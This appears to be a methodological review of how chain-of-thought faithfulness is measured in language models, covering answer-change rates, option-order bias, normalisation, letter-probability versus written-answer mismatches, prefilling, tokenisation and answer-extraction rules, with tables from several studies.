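TruthfulQA shows this because the correct option always comes first in the original file, so accuracy is the share of questions on which the model picks A. The smallest Pythia model scored 100% without reasoning and 98.2% with it. After Bentham and colleagues shuffled the options, those scores fell to 26.0% and 26.6%, about what guessing would give.

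A letter preference can also make a model's answers change. On the same unshuffled file, the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model picked A on 10% of questions without reasoning and 61% with it, and its same-answer rate was only 14%. With shuffled options, its accuracy was 24% without reasoning and 21% with it, so there is no sign that the reasoning helped. Adding a chain of thought to the prompt seems to have changed which letter the model favoured, although the usual interpretation of such a low same-answer rate is that the model depends heavily on its reasoning.

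### Giving the two conditions different orders

Bentham and colleagues shuffled the options in two ways. In the "same" setting, the model saw one shuffled order both with and without reasoning. In the "different" setting, it saw one order without reasoning and another with it. These are the results on ARC Challenge, with accuracies from the "same" setting:

| Model | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Same-answer rate, same order | Same-answer rate, different orders |
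|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia DPO 70M | 24.6% | 24.8% | 99.8% | 23.0% |
| Pythia DPO 410M | 25.0% | 25.4% | 84.0% | 24.6% |
| Pythia DPO 2.8B | 27.6% | 25.4% | 32.2% | 22.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 56.6% | 56.1% | 65.1% | 52.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 62.4% | 63.1% | 68.6% | 62.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | 78.3% | 74.7% | 76.8% | 75.2% |

The table leaves out FLAN-T5. In the original option order, the results for its 77-million and 11.3-billion-parameter versions match to two decimal places on both ARC Challenge and ARC Easy, which is probably a reporting error.

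Bentham and colleagues do not state explicitly whether "same answer" means the same letter or the same option. The distinction matters only when the two conditions order the options differently, because otherwise each letter stands for the same option in both. If agreement meant the same letter, a model that always picks A would still show nearly 100% agreement when the orders differ. Agreement for the 70-million-parameter Pythia model fell to 23.0%, so they must have compared the content of the chosen options.

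The size of the fall is also consistent with a model that always picks A. If the two orders are independent, the same option is at A in both 25% of the time. If the experimenters rule out drawing the same order twice, 5 of the 23 remaining orders keep that option at A, or 22%. On 500 questions, 23.0% is compatible with either rate.

Llama 2 70B's results also confirm this inference. The model chose the correct option about 77% of the time in either order, and that option usually had a different letter the second time. If the replication had compared letters, Llama 2 70B's same-answer rate would have dropped towards chance (25%) and the smallest Pythia's would have been near 100%, reversing the ranking of the two models.

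Among the Llama 2 models, the fall shrinks with size, from 13 points at 7 billion parameters to 6 at 13 billion and under 2 at 70 billion. The fall for the largest model is within sampling error, but the fall for the smallest exceeds it, so option order matters even for a model that answers well above chance.

The 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model scores at chance, and it changed 68% of its answers when the order of the options stayed the same. By the unadjusted metric, it depends on its reasoning far more than Llama 2 70B does, although its answers look like guesses in both conditions. In slides for a 2024 conference talk, Bentham and colleagues asked whether faithfulness matters at all when a model can't beat chance. At the least, such a model's same-answer rate can't be interpreted, whether it is high or low.

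Larger models can be sensitive to option order too. *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy* (2024) found that shuffling the options lowered accuracy for every model it tested, by differing amounts. *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (2026), a study of medical questions, found a much bigger effect. After one shuffle, GPT-4o-mini's average accuracy across three question sets fell from 77% to 39%, and the model picked the same content in only 39% of cases. The study attributes this to sensitivity to position. I would want to see this repeated before relying on it, because a scoring mistake could look the same. If the experimenter shuffles the options but not the answer key, the measured accuracy of a model that chooses purely by content also falls towards 25%.

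### From reordering to a normalised metric

The first public version of the paper, from February 2024, made the effect of reordering the options its main result. Bentham and colleagues reported that reordering could lower the metric by 73 percentage points, a figure that matches the smallest Pythia model's average over the eight tasks. They recommended the "different" setting as the more accurate way to measure unfaithfulness.

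The final version moved that setting to an appendix because it changes both the reasoning and the order of the options, so the rate cannot separate their effects on the answer. In the acknowledgements, Bentham and colleagues thank the reviewers for feedback that led to removing a potential confounding variable. They published this version in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, which gave it a reproducibility certification.

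In place of the reordering, the final version keeps the order fixed across the two conditions and measures the letter preference separately. The experimenters ask each question twice without reasoning, shuffling the options in between, and record how often the model repeats its letter. Calling that share N:

normalised unfaithfulness = same-answer rate / N

Bentham and colleagues plot N but do not tabulate it, so the examples here use assumed values. The smallest Pythia model repeats its letter almost every time, so N is assumed to be 1, and its normalised score on ARC Challenge is 0.998 / 1 ≈ 1.0. If Llama 2 70B always chose the same content, that content would appear under the same letter one time in four, giving N = 0.25 and a score of 0.768 / 0.25 ≈ 3.1. A slight letter preference would raise N and lower the score. With N = 0.35, for example, the score would be 2.2.

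These scores are ratios, not percentages. The highest score for a model that chooses purely by content is 4 with four options and 5 with AQuA's five. A model that chooses purely by letter habit scores about 1 however strong the habit is, provided that adding reasoning doesn't shift it, because the numerator and denominator then measure the same thing. This explains why the Pythia models' normalised scores are nearly flat across sizes. The paper says that unfaithfulness "drops significantly" for small models after normalisation, but on this arithmetic the drop is only relative to the capable models, whose scores rise above 1 while the smallest model's stays near it.

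The published descriptions of the metric are less precise than the formula. The paper describes it as comparing how often answers change, though both terms count answers that stay the same. In their slides, Bentham and colleagues write that N measures how often the model gives "the same answer" after shuffling, where the paper says the same letter. If N counted matching content instead, the smallest Pythia model would score about 4 and Llama 2 70B about 1, the reverse of the reported result. N must therefore count letters, as the paper says.

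### Does the rate rise with model size?

Bentham and colleagues report that their open models reproduce the 2023 pattern, in which the same-answer rate falls and then rises as models get larger. They see only the rise in Llama 2, with and without normalisation, and conclude that its turning point lies below 7 billion parameters. They place the turning point for Pythia at 1 billion, far below the 13 billion for the Anthropic models.

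The Pythia turning point is fragile. Averaging the tables for the "same" setting over the eight tasks gives these same-answer rates:

| Version of the paper | Pythia 1B | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 28% | 30% |
| Final | 36% | 32% | 29% |

Several of the Pythia rows changed between versions. On ARC Challenge, for instance, the figure for the 1-billion-parameter model went from 12.7% to 38.2%. In the final tables, the rate keeps falling as the models get larger, and the upturn remains only in the results for the original, unshuffled option order. All three models score at about chance, so the upturn was never good evidence about reasoning.

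The Llama 2 trend is better supported, but it has exceptions. With the same option order in both conditions, the rate rose from the 7-billion to the 70-billion-parameter model on six of the eight tasks. It fell on AQuA and MMLU, the two tasks where reasoning most improved the largest model's accuracy, by 10 and 12 points.

MMLU allows an especially useful comparison, because the two larger Llama 2 models do almost equally well there without reasoning:

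| Llama 2 on MMLU, same order | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Same-answer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13B | 54.8% | 55.6% | 63.0% |
| 70B | 52.8% | 64.4% | 56.2% |

Here the larger model changes more of its answers and gains much more from doing so. This is the opposite of what one would expect if larger models generally depended less on their reasoning. The 70-billion-parameter model ran at reduced numerical precision and on only 500 of the MMLU questions, but the difference in same-answer rates is larger than sampling error would usually produce.

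On the addition problems, where the models write a number instead of choosing a letter, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model had the lowest same-answer rate for both two-digit and three-digit sums. Lanham and colleagues had found that difficulty affected the result, and Bentham and colleagues suggest that three model sizes may be too few to show this effect. As in 2023, the experimenters dropped models whose written answers they could not extract reliably, which in 2024 meant all of the Pythia and FLAN-T5 models.

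### The correlation with accuracy

Bentham and colleagues next measured how well accuracy alone predicts the metric, using R², the share of the metric's variation that a straight-line fit on accuracy accounts for. Each data point is one model on one task, with accuracy measured after reasoning.

| Metric | R² with accuracy, final version | R² with accuracy, first version |
|---|---|---|
| Same-answer rate, not normalised | 0.025 | 0.059 |
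| Normalised same-answer rate | 0.740 | not used |
| Same-answer rate, different orders | 0.862 | 0.912 |

The paper's tables suggest that, among models that can do the tasks, the plain same-answer rate followed accuracy even without normalisation, which raised the pooled R² from 0.025 to 0.740. For the 24 Llama 2 results alone, R² is about 0.87 without normalisation when both conditions share an option order, and also about 0.87 when the orders differ. The pooled figure was low without normalisation because the Pythia models combine chance accuracy with same-answer rates anywhere from 20% to nearly 100%.

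Part of the correlation is arithmetic. If a₀ is accuracy without reasoning and a₁ accuracy with it, both as fractions, then

a₀ + a₁ − 1 ≤ same-answer rate ≤ 1 − |a₀ − a₁|

The left side holds because two sets of correct answers that each cover most of the questions must overlap, and the answer is the same wherever they do. The right side holds because a question answered correctly in only one condition has a changed answer. Llama 2 70B had accuracies of 93.1% and 90.9% on ARC Easy, so its same-answer rate, measured at 91%, had to be between 84% and 98% whatever role the reasoning played.

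Using different option orders also determines the same-answer rate at the bottom of the accuracy scale. A model that ignores the content of four options is right a quarter of the time and gives the same answer across two orders a quarter of the time. Results are therefore nearly guaranteed to fit a straight line from 25% to 100% at both ends, and only those in the middle can depart from it. For example, with different orders, Llama 2 70B had 38% accuracy on AQuA after reasoning but a same-answer rate of only 24%, close to the 20% expected by chance with five options.

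Normalisation itself adds a link between the score and accuracy, because N falls as a model starts choosing by content, which is also what raises accuracy above chance. For example, two models might both keep 75% of their answers when reasoning is added. If the first does so because it habitually picks certain letters, N is about 0.75 and its score is 1. If the second chooses by content, N is about 0.25 and its score is 3. The second model looks three times as unfaithful, although adding reasoning changed both models' answers equally often. The 0.740 is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that faithfulness itself varies with accuracy.

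### What follows if the metric tracks accuracy

Bentham and colleagues conclude that the rate at which answers change should be used to assess faithfulness only with great caution. They reject the inference that a more accurate model must have less faithful reasoning. Capable models often write reasoning that people find plausible, yet the metric would imply that these models reason differently from people on any task they do well.

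One reply is that the correlation is expected, since accurate models can often answer from the question alone. On this view, the same-answer rate is a valid measure of whether a model needs its reasoning to answer. The Llama 2 results on MMLU support this reply, since the rate fell where reasoning made a real difference to accuracy. Lanham and colleagues had concluded only that evidence of faithfulness is missing when answers don't change, writing that there is "no strong reason to believe" such reasoning faithful.

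Bentham and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that a capable model may already hold the information from its reasoning steps in its parameters and use it without writing it down. The chain could then describe the model's process correctly even though deleting the text leaves the answer unchanged. To test this, they propose locating the parameters that hold the knowledge behind each step, disturbing them, and comparing the effect on the answer with that of disturbing random parameters. If the chain is faithful, disturbing the targeted parameters should do more damage. They leave this experiment to future work. No answer extraction method can replace it, because extracting answers more accurately only improves the estimate of whether the model needed the text.

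I think the reply refutes the claim that the metric is worthless because it correlates with accuracy, but the main warning still holds. A difference in same-answer rates between two models is weak evidence of a difference in faithfulness if one of them could already answer most of the questions without reasoning. Comparing models with similar accuracy in the no-reasoning condition, as on MMLU, avoids much of this problem.

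The same-answer metric makes accurate models look unfaithful, but other measures of faithfulness relate to accuracy differently. Angdembay (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, reanalysed expert labels collected by Shen and colleagues and found that 69% of the chains labelled unfaithful led to wrong answers. Flagging every wrong answer identified unfaithful chains with an AUROC of 0.696 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). This matched or beat every purpose-built metric, though a language model prompted to act as a judge reached 0.782. The experts judged from the text, so they may have counted a visible error against a chain even when the model relied on that chain.

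Faithfulness as judged by the expert labels is not equivalent to accuracy either. Shen and colleagues found that higher accuracy did not necessarily go with fewer unfaithful chains, and that stronger models still produced many of them. Liu and colleagues, using their own measures, found no consistently clear association between unfaithfulness and correct answers across datasets and models. Their measure for the answer step did rise with the model's uncertainty about its final answer, with rank correlations from 0.33 to 0.80. The same-answer rate would tend to fall as uncertainty rises, because adding reasoning is least likely to change an answer the model is already sure of.

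## When the most probable letter differs from the written answer

Bentham and colleagues corrected for models that favour one letter, but they still took the highest-ranked letter to be the model's answer. Two 2024 studies led by Xinpeng Wang of LMU Munich checked whether that letter matches the answer a model writes when it can reply freely. For some models, the two differed on more than half the questions. Neither study measured faithfulness, and the models they tested are now outdated, but their mismatch rates help show how much the choice of readout alone could shift an answer-change rate.

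### The 2024 mismatch rates

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, tested six chat models: the three sizes of Llama 2, two versions of Mistral 7B, and Mixtral 8x7B. They used questions from MMLU and 414 questions about public issues from OpinionQA, which turns Pew Research Center opinion surveys into multiple-choice prompts. For each prompt, they recorded which option letter had the highest probability as the first token of the reply, then let the model write its full reply at temperature zero.

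To find the option in a written reply, they first searched for a letter followed by a full stop, which agreed with human labels on only 55% of survey replies. They then fine-tuned Mistral 7B on hand-labelled replies, and this classifier reached 99%. The companion study, *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), trained a similar classifier for MMLU and added Google's Gemma 7B to the models tested. The MMLU prompt asked for only a single letter. Labelling errors of about 1% are too rare to explain the mismatches below.

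| Model on MMLU | Top letter differs from written answer | Accuracy, top letter | Accuracy, written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 56.8% | 30.2% | 50.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 34.9% | 41.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 40.2% | 47.6% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 51.2% | 52.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 53.9% | 55.6% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.2% | 53.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 65.9% | 66.3% |

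The Gemma row comes from the companion study, which also reports 43.1% instead of 41.0% for the written answers of Llama 2 7B. Comparing accuracy alone would miss much of the disagreement. The two readouts of Mistral 7B v0.1 differ by less than a percentage point in accuracy but give different answers on 15% of the questions.

Many mismatches arise because the reply doesn't begin with a letter. A model may open with "Sure!", and ranking the letters at that position then compares tokens the model wasn't about to write. Llama 2 always began with a space token, and Gemma usually repeated "Answer:" before giving its letter, so Wang and colleagues also read the letter probabilities at the second token for Llama 2 and the third for Gemma. This made the letter readout slightly more robust, but still less robust than the written answers. That is surprising for Gemma, because reading the letter where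 the model writes it should recover the written answer.

Refusals also cause mismatches. Llama 2 7B refused all 895 questions in MMLU's moral scenarios subject, but the letter readout still recorded a choice for each one. MMLU's test set has 14,042 questions, so this subject accounts for about 6 percentage points of the model's 51% mismatch rate. Refusals were more common on the opinion questions, where the mismatch rate was 66% for the smallest Llama 2 model and 13% for the largest.

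The prompt can also shift the most probable letter without a matching shift in the written answers. When *My Answer is C* used a format example ending in "Answer: C", Llama 2 70B's most probable letter was C about 85% of the time, compared with 32% when it was instructed to start with a letter. Its written answers stayed more evenly spread across the letters.

Both studies shuffled the options and measured how consistently the model chose the same content. They used entropy, which is zero if the choice never varies. These are the MMLU results from the companion study:

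| Model | Entropy, top letter | Entropy, written answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1.04 | 0.68 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

Written answers were steadier than the most probable letters wherever the two readouts often disagreed. Part of this may come from refusals, since a model that refuses under every ordering has an entropy of zero. On the opinion questions, written answers were at least as steady as the most probable letters for every model except Mixtral. An unsteady readout is a problem for a faithfulness test because removing the chain of thought also changes the prompt, so some letters may change for reasons unrelated to the reasoning.

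### Supplying the opening of the answer

The prompts in both studies ended with "Answer:" in the user's turn, so the model could begin its reply with any text. Lanham and colleagues wrote the start of the reply themselves, up to an open bracket, and so did Bentham and colleagues. The 51.4% mismatch for Llama 2 7B therefore does not apply to Bentham and colleagues' results for the same model.

Prefilling means writing the start of a model's reply for it. In *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025) tested this on eight open models and fourteen question sets, using the opening "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:". They counted how often the most probable token in the whole vocabulary was a valid option letter.

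| Model | MMLU, no opening | MMLU, prefilled | OpenBookQA, no opening | OpenBookQA, prefilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.5% | 99.3% | 20.4% | 99.8% |
| Qwen2 7B | 85.9% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 100.0% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 27.6% | 61.9% | 34.6% | 77.2% |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.7% | 41.2% | 42.6% | 88.0% |

With prefilling, Llama 3.1's most probable next token was almost always a letter, but Phi-4's was still something else on most MMLU questions. The 2023 prompt, which leaves a bracket open, may work better than this one.

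A model can rank the answer letters accurately even when its most probable token is rarely a letter. Without prefilling, a letter was Llama 3.1 8B's most probable token on only 2.4% of the questions in SciQ, a science set, yet its highest-ranked letter was correct on 97.1%. Gemma 2 9B's ranking was much less accurate without prefilling. On ARC Easy, its highest-ranked letter was correct on 38.6% of questions without prefilling and 96.6% with it. If a faithfulness study took Gemma's no-reasoning answers without prefilling, and accuracy after reasoning was also 96.6%, at least 58% of the answers would change after reasoning (the difference between the two accuracies), even though the model could already answer nearly all the questions without it.

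Prefilling the reply with "The answer is (" removes the mismatches caused by how a reply opens, such as with "Sure!", a repeated "Answer:" or a leading space. At temperature zero, the model continues from the bracket with its most probable token, so if that token is a letter, the most probable letter and the written answer agree. Cappelletti and colleagues also describe replies such as "A possible answer could be C", where the first token is a valid letter but is used as an article. "A" is unlikely to be an article after an open bracket.

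Prefilling the opening of the reply keeps refusals out of the data, but the forced letter still differs from what a user would have seen if the model would have refused. The two can also differ because a free reply may include a sentence or two of reasoning before the letter, and that reasoning can change the answer. A short free reply is closer to normal use, but this possible reasoning makes it less suitable for the no-reasoning condition, where the experimenter wants to know what the model answers without reasoning.

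Cappelletti and colleagues found that the most probable letter after a prefilled opening was often at least as accurate as a free reply on OpenBookQA and two other datasets. Comparing accuracies cannot show how many mismatches remain, because two methods can be equally accurate and still give different answers on many questions, as the Mistral results show.

### One letter, several tokens

Even after fixing the position, the experimenter has to decide which tokens count as the letter. In Llama 3.1's vocabulary, "D" and "D" with a space before it are separate tokens. An experimenter can end the prompt with "Answer:" and a space, then score the plain letter, or end it at the colon and score the letter with the space. Published work uses both conventions. *Mind the Gap* (2025), by Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and von der Wense, compares them on 15 open models using MMLU, ARC Easy, ARC Challenge, HellaSwag,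 OpenBookQA and TruthfulQA. Lanham and colleagues also used all six datasets.

On MMLU, scoring the spaced letter instead of the plain letter raised every model's accuracy by 0.1 to 2.5 points, a statistically significant gain for 13 of the 15. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct led by 82.3% to 81.9% with the plain letter, but Qwen 2.5 72B led by 83.2% to 82.6% with the spaced letter. The largest effect was on HellaSwag, where Qwen 2.5 72B gained 11.7 points, so the two conventions must have produced different answers on at least 11.7% of those questions. Calibration, the match between a model's stated probabilities and how often it is right, improved for 12 of the 15 models on MMLU. For Gemma 3 4B, the average calibration error fell from 7.4 to 1.7 points.

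The effect was much smaller after a chain of thought. These are the accuracies of Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU:

| Condition | Plain letter | Spaced letter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 61.5% | 63.9% | 2.5 points |
| Chain of thought | 69.6% | 70.1% | 0.5 points |
| Apparent gain from reasoning | 8.2 points | 6.2 points | |

The difference after reasoning was not statistically significant. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the letter is easier to extract once the model has reasoned its way to an answer. The last row, calculated from their figures, shows that the measured gain from reasoning is about a quarter smaller when the experimenter scores spaced letters instead of plain ones.

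Attaching the space to the answer still raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy, from 62.1% to 64.2%, even when the option labels were in brackets. Faithfulness studies that end their prompt at an open bracket should therefore leave the space before the bracket where the tokenizer would normally put it.

Capital and lower-case letters raise a similar problem. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), a study of defences against jailbreaks, combines the scores of equivalent tokens and reports many cases in which this changed the top answer. Suppose "B" has a probability of 0.35, "A" 0.30, "a" 0.15 and "b" 0.05. The most probable token is "B", but the two forms of A total 0.45, against 0.40 for B. The study describes its method as summing logits, the raw scores from which probabilities are computed, but only summing the probabilities gives a letter's total probability.

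### Newer models and partial probabilities

The mismatch can be negligible in newer models. In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three Qwen3 models (4, 8 and 14 billion parameters) answer reading-comprehension questions on 240 passages, working from short notes. Whenever the parser found a written answer, that answer matched the most probable letter. Scoring letters with and without a leading space gave the same option on 96 to 98% of questions. The result shows that close agreement is possible, but not how common it is, because the prompt asked for exactly one of the letters and all three models belong to one family.

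The same study shows that a restricted readout can fail badly when the model is about to output something other than a permitted answer. Its main prompt quoted a multiple-choice question, including the instruction to answer with a letter, and then asked how many of a hundred readers would get it right, with five numbers allowed. The Qwen3 models usually started by answering the quoted question. For each model, a letter was the most probable token on at least 95% of 64 such prompts, and the median total probability of the permitted numbers was below two in a hundred million. The readout still returned a forecast, but it predicted the reader's success no better than chance. Prefilling the start of the forecast raised its AUROC from 0.49 to 0.62.

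Guo and colleagues recommend reporting the total probability of the permitted answers and checking which token ranks first in the whole vocabulary. A low total is a warning sign, but the ranking of the permitted answers can still be useful. In another test, the words "True" and "False" together had a median probability below one in ten million, but comparing their probabilities separated the Qwen3 models' right answers from their wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.86. A faithfulness study could report these checks separately for answers with and without reasoning, since a readout that works in one condition may fail in the other.

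For commercial models, whether the most probable letter can be identified often depends on which probabilities the interface returns. *MORABLES* (2025), a test of moral reasoning with fables, reports that OpenAI's interface for GPT-4o returned log-probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens, and that the option letters were consistently among them. If at least one option letter appears in such a list, the highest-ranked one is the most probable, because no missing token is more probable than those listed. If none appears, the most probable letter is unknown. Adding up the probabilities of different forms of a letter is less reliable, because some forms may be missing from the list.

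*MORABLES* found no access to letter probabilities for Gemini Flash 2.0, Claude 3.5 or the reasoning models it tested, o3-mini and DeepSeek R1. Researchers with open models can decide where to measure these probabilities by letting a reasoning model write its own cue. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) measures them at the first token for ordinary models. For reasoning models, which may write up to 512 tokens, it measures them just after the model writes "Answer:". At that point the most probable letter and the written letter should nearly always match. A faithfulness study that measured at the first token without reasoning and after "Answer:" with reasoning would have most of its mismatches in the no-reasoning condition.

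### How much mismatch can move the answer-change rate

No study found so far measures chain-of-thought faithfulness on the same questions with both letter probabilities and written answers, so the size of the shift has to be inferred. A few come close. *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares answers given immediately after a model's private reasoning with answers given after a further explanation. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, about 30% of answers differed for every model except QwQ. But the explanation also gives the model more room to reason, so the difference doesn't come only from how the answer was extracted. Shen and colleagues ran both early answering and a test based on token probabilities, but as separate measures of faithfulness. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) compares first-token probabilities, direct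 written answers and written answers after reasoning to study preferences for particular options.

The mismatch rates do limit how far apart the two answer-change rates can be. Let m₀ be the share of questions on which the readouts disagree without reasoning, and m₁ the share on which they disagree with reasoning. If they agree in both conditions on some question, they also agree on whether its answer changed. They can differ about a change only where they disagree in at least one condition, and those questions make up at most m₀ + m₁ of the total:

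|letter answer-change rate − written answer-change rate| ≤ m₀ + m₁

The limit holds only if both rates cover the same questions and a refusal or parse failure counts as an answer of its own. If one readout drops the questions that end in a refusal or parse failure, the two rates have different denominators.

In Bentham and colleagues' Llama 2 results on MMLU, the 70-billion-parameter model changed 43.8% of its answers when scored by the most probable letter. Suppose that letter differed from the written answer on 13.2% of questions without reasoning, the mismatch reported in *My Answer is C*, and never differed after reasoning. The written answer-change rate could then be anywhere from 30.6% to 57.0%. The 13-billion-parameter model changed 37.0% of its answers, and its published mismatch of 35.3% gives a range of 1.7% to 72.3% under the same assumptions. These ranges overlap, so scoring the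 written answers could reverse the order of the two models. Bentham and colleagues prefilled the answer, so the real mismatch was probably much smaller, but they did not measure it.

The actual shift is usually well below the limit, because some mismatches add a change and others hide one. Assume again that the readouts agree after reasoning. Let u be the share of questions where only the written no-reasoning answer matches the final answer, and v the share where only the top letter does. Then

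letter answer-change rate − written answer-change rate = u − v

When neither the most probable letter nor the written answer matches the final answer, both readouts count a change. If the 13.2% consisted of 8% in u, 3% in v and 2.2% in neither, the letter rate would be 5 points higher than the written-answer rate. The share u would probably exceed v when written answers are more accurate than letters and reasoning leads to the right answer, but no published figures give the split.

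It also matters whether the errors affect the same questions in both conditions. Suppose 10% of written answers change when the model reasons, and written answers are spread evenly over four letters. Suppose also that the letter readout returns A on a random 17.6% of questions, whatever the model would write. The readout will match the written answer by chance on a quarter of those questions, so the two will differ on 13.2% of all questions.

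| Where the readout wrongly returns A | Measured answer-change rate |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 10.0% |
| The same questions with and without reasoning | 8.2% |
| Only without reasoning | 21.4% |
| Separately chosen questions in each condition | 28.5% |

If the error affects the same questions with and without reasoning, the readout returns A both times, which adds no false changes but hides the real changes on those questions. If the error occurs only without reasoning, the readout returns A before reasoning and the model's real answer afterwards, so three-quarters of the affected questions appear to change. The measured dependence on reasoning is then more than twice the true value.

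The available evidence suggests that errors occur mostly in the no-reasoning condition. The model usually has a stated letter to copy only after reasoning, and the effect of tokenising the space shrank by about four-fifths once Llama 3.1 8B had reasoned. Letter probabilities are therefore more likely to exaggerate a capable model's reliance on its reasoning than to understate it. The risk is greatest where few answers actually change. Lanham and colleagues found that reasoning changed fewer than 10% of answers on ARC Easy. Even Mixtral's mismatch of 9.0%, the lowest in the 2024 studies, would be about as large as that effect.

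## Extracting an answer from generated reasoning

Scoring a model's written answer avoids any mismatch between its most probable letter and its reply, but the experimenter needs a rule for finding that answer. Finding it can be hard after a page of reasoning, because the model may have named several options, changed its mind, or ended with the wording of an option instead of its letter. Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Answers in Thought Matters*, tested how much the rule affects the scores of reasoning models, which write long private reasoning before they reply. They measured accuracy, not faithfulness, but any answer-change rate based on written answers also needs such a rule.

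### Five rules and one reply

Jo and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and two 8-billion-parameter models trained on the output of DeepSeek's R1, one built on Llama and one on Qwen3. Their main test was MMLU, with outputs limited to 4,096 tokens. If an extraction rule found no answer, they marked the response wrong.

| Rule | What it looks for |
|---|---|
| strict-match | a set phrase such as "The answer is", and the text after it |
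| flexible-extract | a letter from A to D in brackets, near the end |
| instructed-format | an answer field that the prompt tells the model to fill in |
| answer-is-correct | a letter in any of several phrasings, such as "X is the answer" |
| last-extract | the last capital from A to D that stands alone |

The first two come from lm-evaluation-harness, the open-source testing software that Biderman and colleagues described. As printed, strict-match requires a capital T, so "So the answer is B" doesn't match. The last-extract pattern requires another character after the letter, so it would miss a B at the end of a reply. It would also accept the article in "A warm wind" as option A.

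The rules gave very different results on one Qwen3-32B response, which ended with the wording of an option inside mathematical formatting. Strict-match returned nothing. Answer-is-correct missed the formatted conclusion and took an answer from the private reasoning. Instructed-format extracted the option's wording, which would not match a letter in the answer key. Last-extract returned C, but only because that wording included the unit "C". Flexible-extract extracted the final answer correctly.

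Scores varied accordingly. These are accuracies on MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten options per question:

| Rule | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-8B | R1-Llama-8B | R1-Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| strict-match | 15.3% | 15.7% | 6.8% | 10.9% |
| flexible-extract | 47.2% | 47.1% | 38.0% | 41.3% |
| last-extract | 66.8% | 62.0% | 42.2% | 45.3% |
| answer-is-correct | 68.4% | 64.2% | 37.6% | 53.5% |
| the harness's own MMLU-Pro rule | 72.1% | 64.6% | 43.3% | 58.3% |

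For Qwen3-32B, the first and last rows differ by 57 points, so those two rules must have given different results on at least 57% of the questions. The choice of rule also changes the gap between models. The two R1 models are 3 points apart under last-extract and 16 points apart under answer-is-correct.

On MMLU, the order of the three Qwen3 models depended on the rule. The smallest model ranked first under strict-match and flexible-extract but last under answer-is-correct, which put the 14-billion-parameter model first. The paper's text conflicts with its tables on the two R1 models. The text ranks the Llama-based model higher under answer-is-correct, but in the tables the Qwen-based model scored 77.6% under that rule and the Llama-based model never exceeded 64.8% under any of the five.

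Jo and colleagues suspect that undisclosed extraction rules explain some of the gaps between published and reproduced scores. When they applied a public leaderboard's extraction rules to their own outputs, Qwen3-32B scored 63.0% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 79.8% on the leaderboard. The prompts also differed, so the gap can't be attributed to the extraction rules alone.

### Asking the model to restate its answer

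One remedy, Answer Regeneration, gives the model the original question and its complete output, adds the cue "Answer:", and has it respond without further reasoning. On multiple-choice questions, the experimenter can then compare the probabilities the model assigns to the answer letters. Answer Regeneration gave all five models higher accuracy on MMLU than the best extraction rule for each, and with it the larger Qwen3 models scored higher than the smaller ones.

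The researchers read the reasoning themselves in 300 cases where the restated and extracted answers differed, and the restated answer matched their reading far more often than the extracted answer did. This is better evidence that the restated answers are the ones the models gave than the higher scores and tidier ranking, which don't prove it. However, the researchers report no results for cases where the model gave no definite answer or named several letters, which will often happen when an experimenter has cut the chain short.

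The same paper contains an accidental demonstration of how extraction affects the measured benefit of reasoning. To show that reasoning helps, Jo and colleagues compared letter probabilities without reasoning to extracted answers with it. Substituting their restated answers gives a second estimate of the gain, calculated here from their figures:

| Model on MMLU | No reasoning, letters | Reasoning, best rule | Reasoning, restated | Gain, best rule | Gain, restated |
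|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 78.4% | 82.1% | 87.1% | 3.7 | 8.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 75.7% | 83.8% | 85.0% | 8.1 | 9.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 72.2% | 82.1% | 83.3% | 9.9 | 11.1 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 53.0% | 64.8% | 68.8% | 11.8 | 15.8 |
| R1-Qwen3-8B | 66.2% | 77.6% | 80.7% | 11.4 | 14.5 |

The largest Qwen3 model seems to gain less than half as much from reasoning as the next largest when answers are extracted, but almost as much when they are restated. If smaller gains are taken as evidence that larger models depend less on their reasoning, the decline is steep with extracted answers and slight with restated ones. The restated figures are the better comparison because they come from the same kind of readout as the no-reasoning condition.

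Asking a model to restate its answer also forces an answer, much like the closing question in the 2023 Anthropic study. If a test has already cut the reasoning short and required an answer, the restatement request forces a second one, which can differ from the first. Jo and colleagues acknowledge that some regenerated answers could contradict the model's original answer. A faithfulness study using this method would therefore measure changes in the restated answer, which may not be the answer a user would have seen.

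The model that restates the answer also sees the question, so it can answer from its own knowledge. Jo and colleagues tested this by having other models restate R1-Llama-8B's answers. With three models of about a billion parameters or fewer, accuracy was 67.5 to 68.9%, close to the 68.8% R1-Llama-8B reached when restating its own answers. The small models presumably copied the answer from the output. Qwen3-8B reached 72.5% on the same outputs. It may have extracted the answers more accurately, or it may have corrected some of the reasoning.

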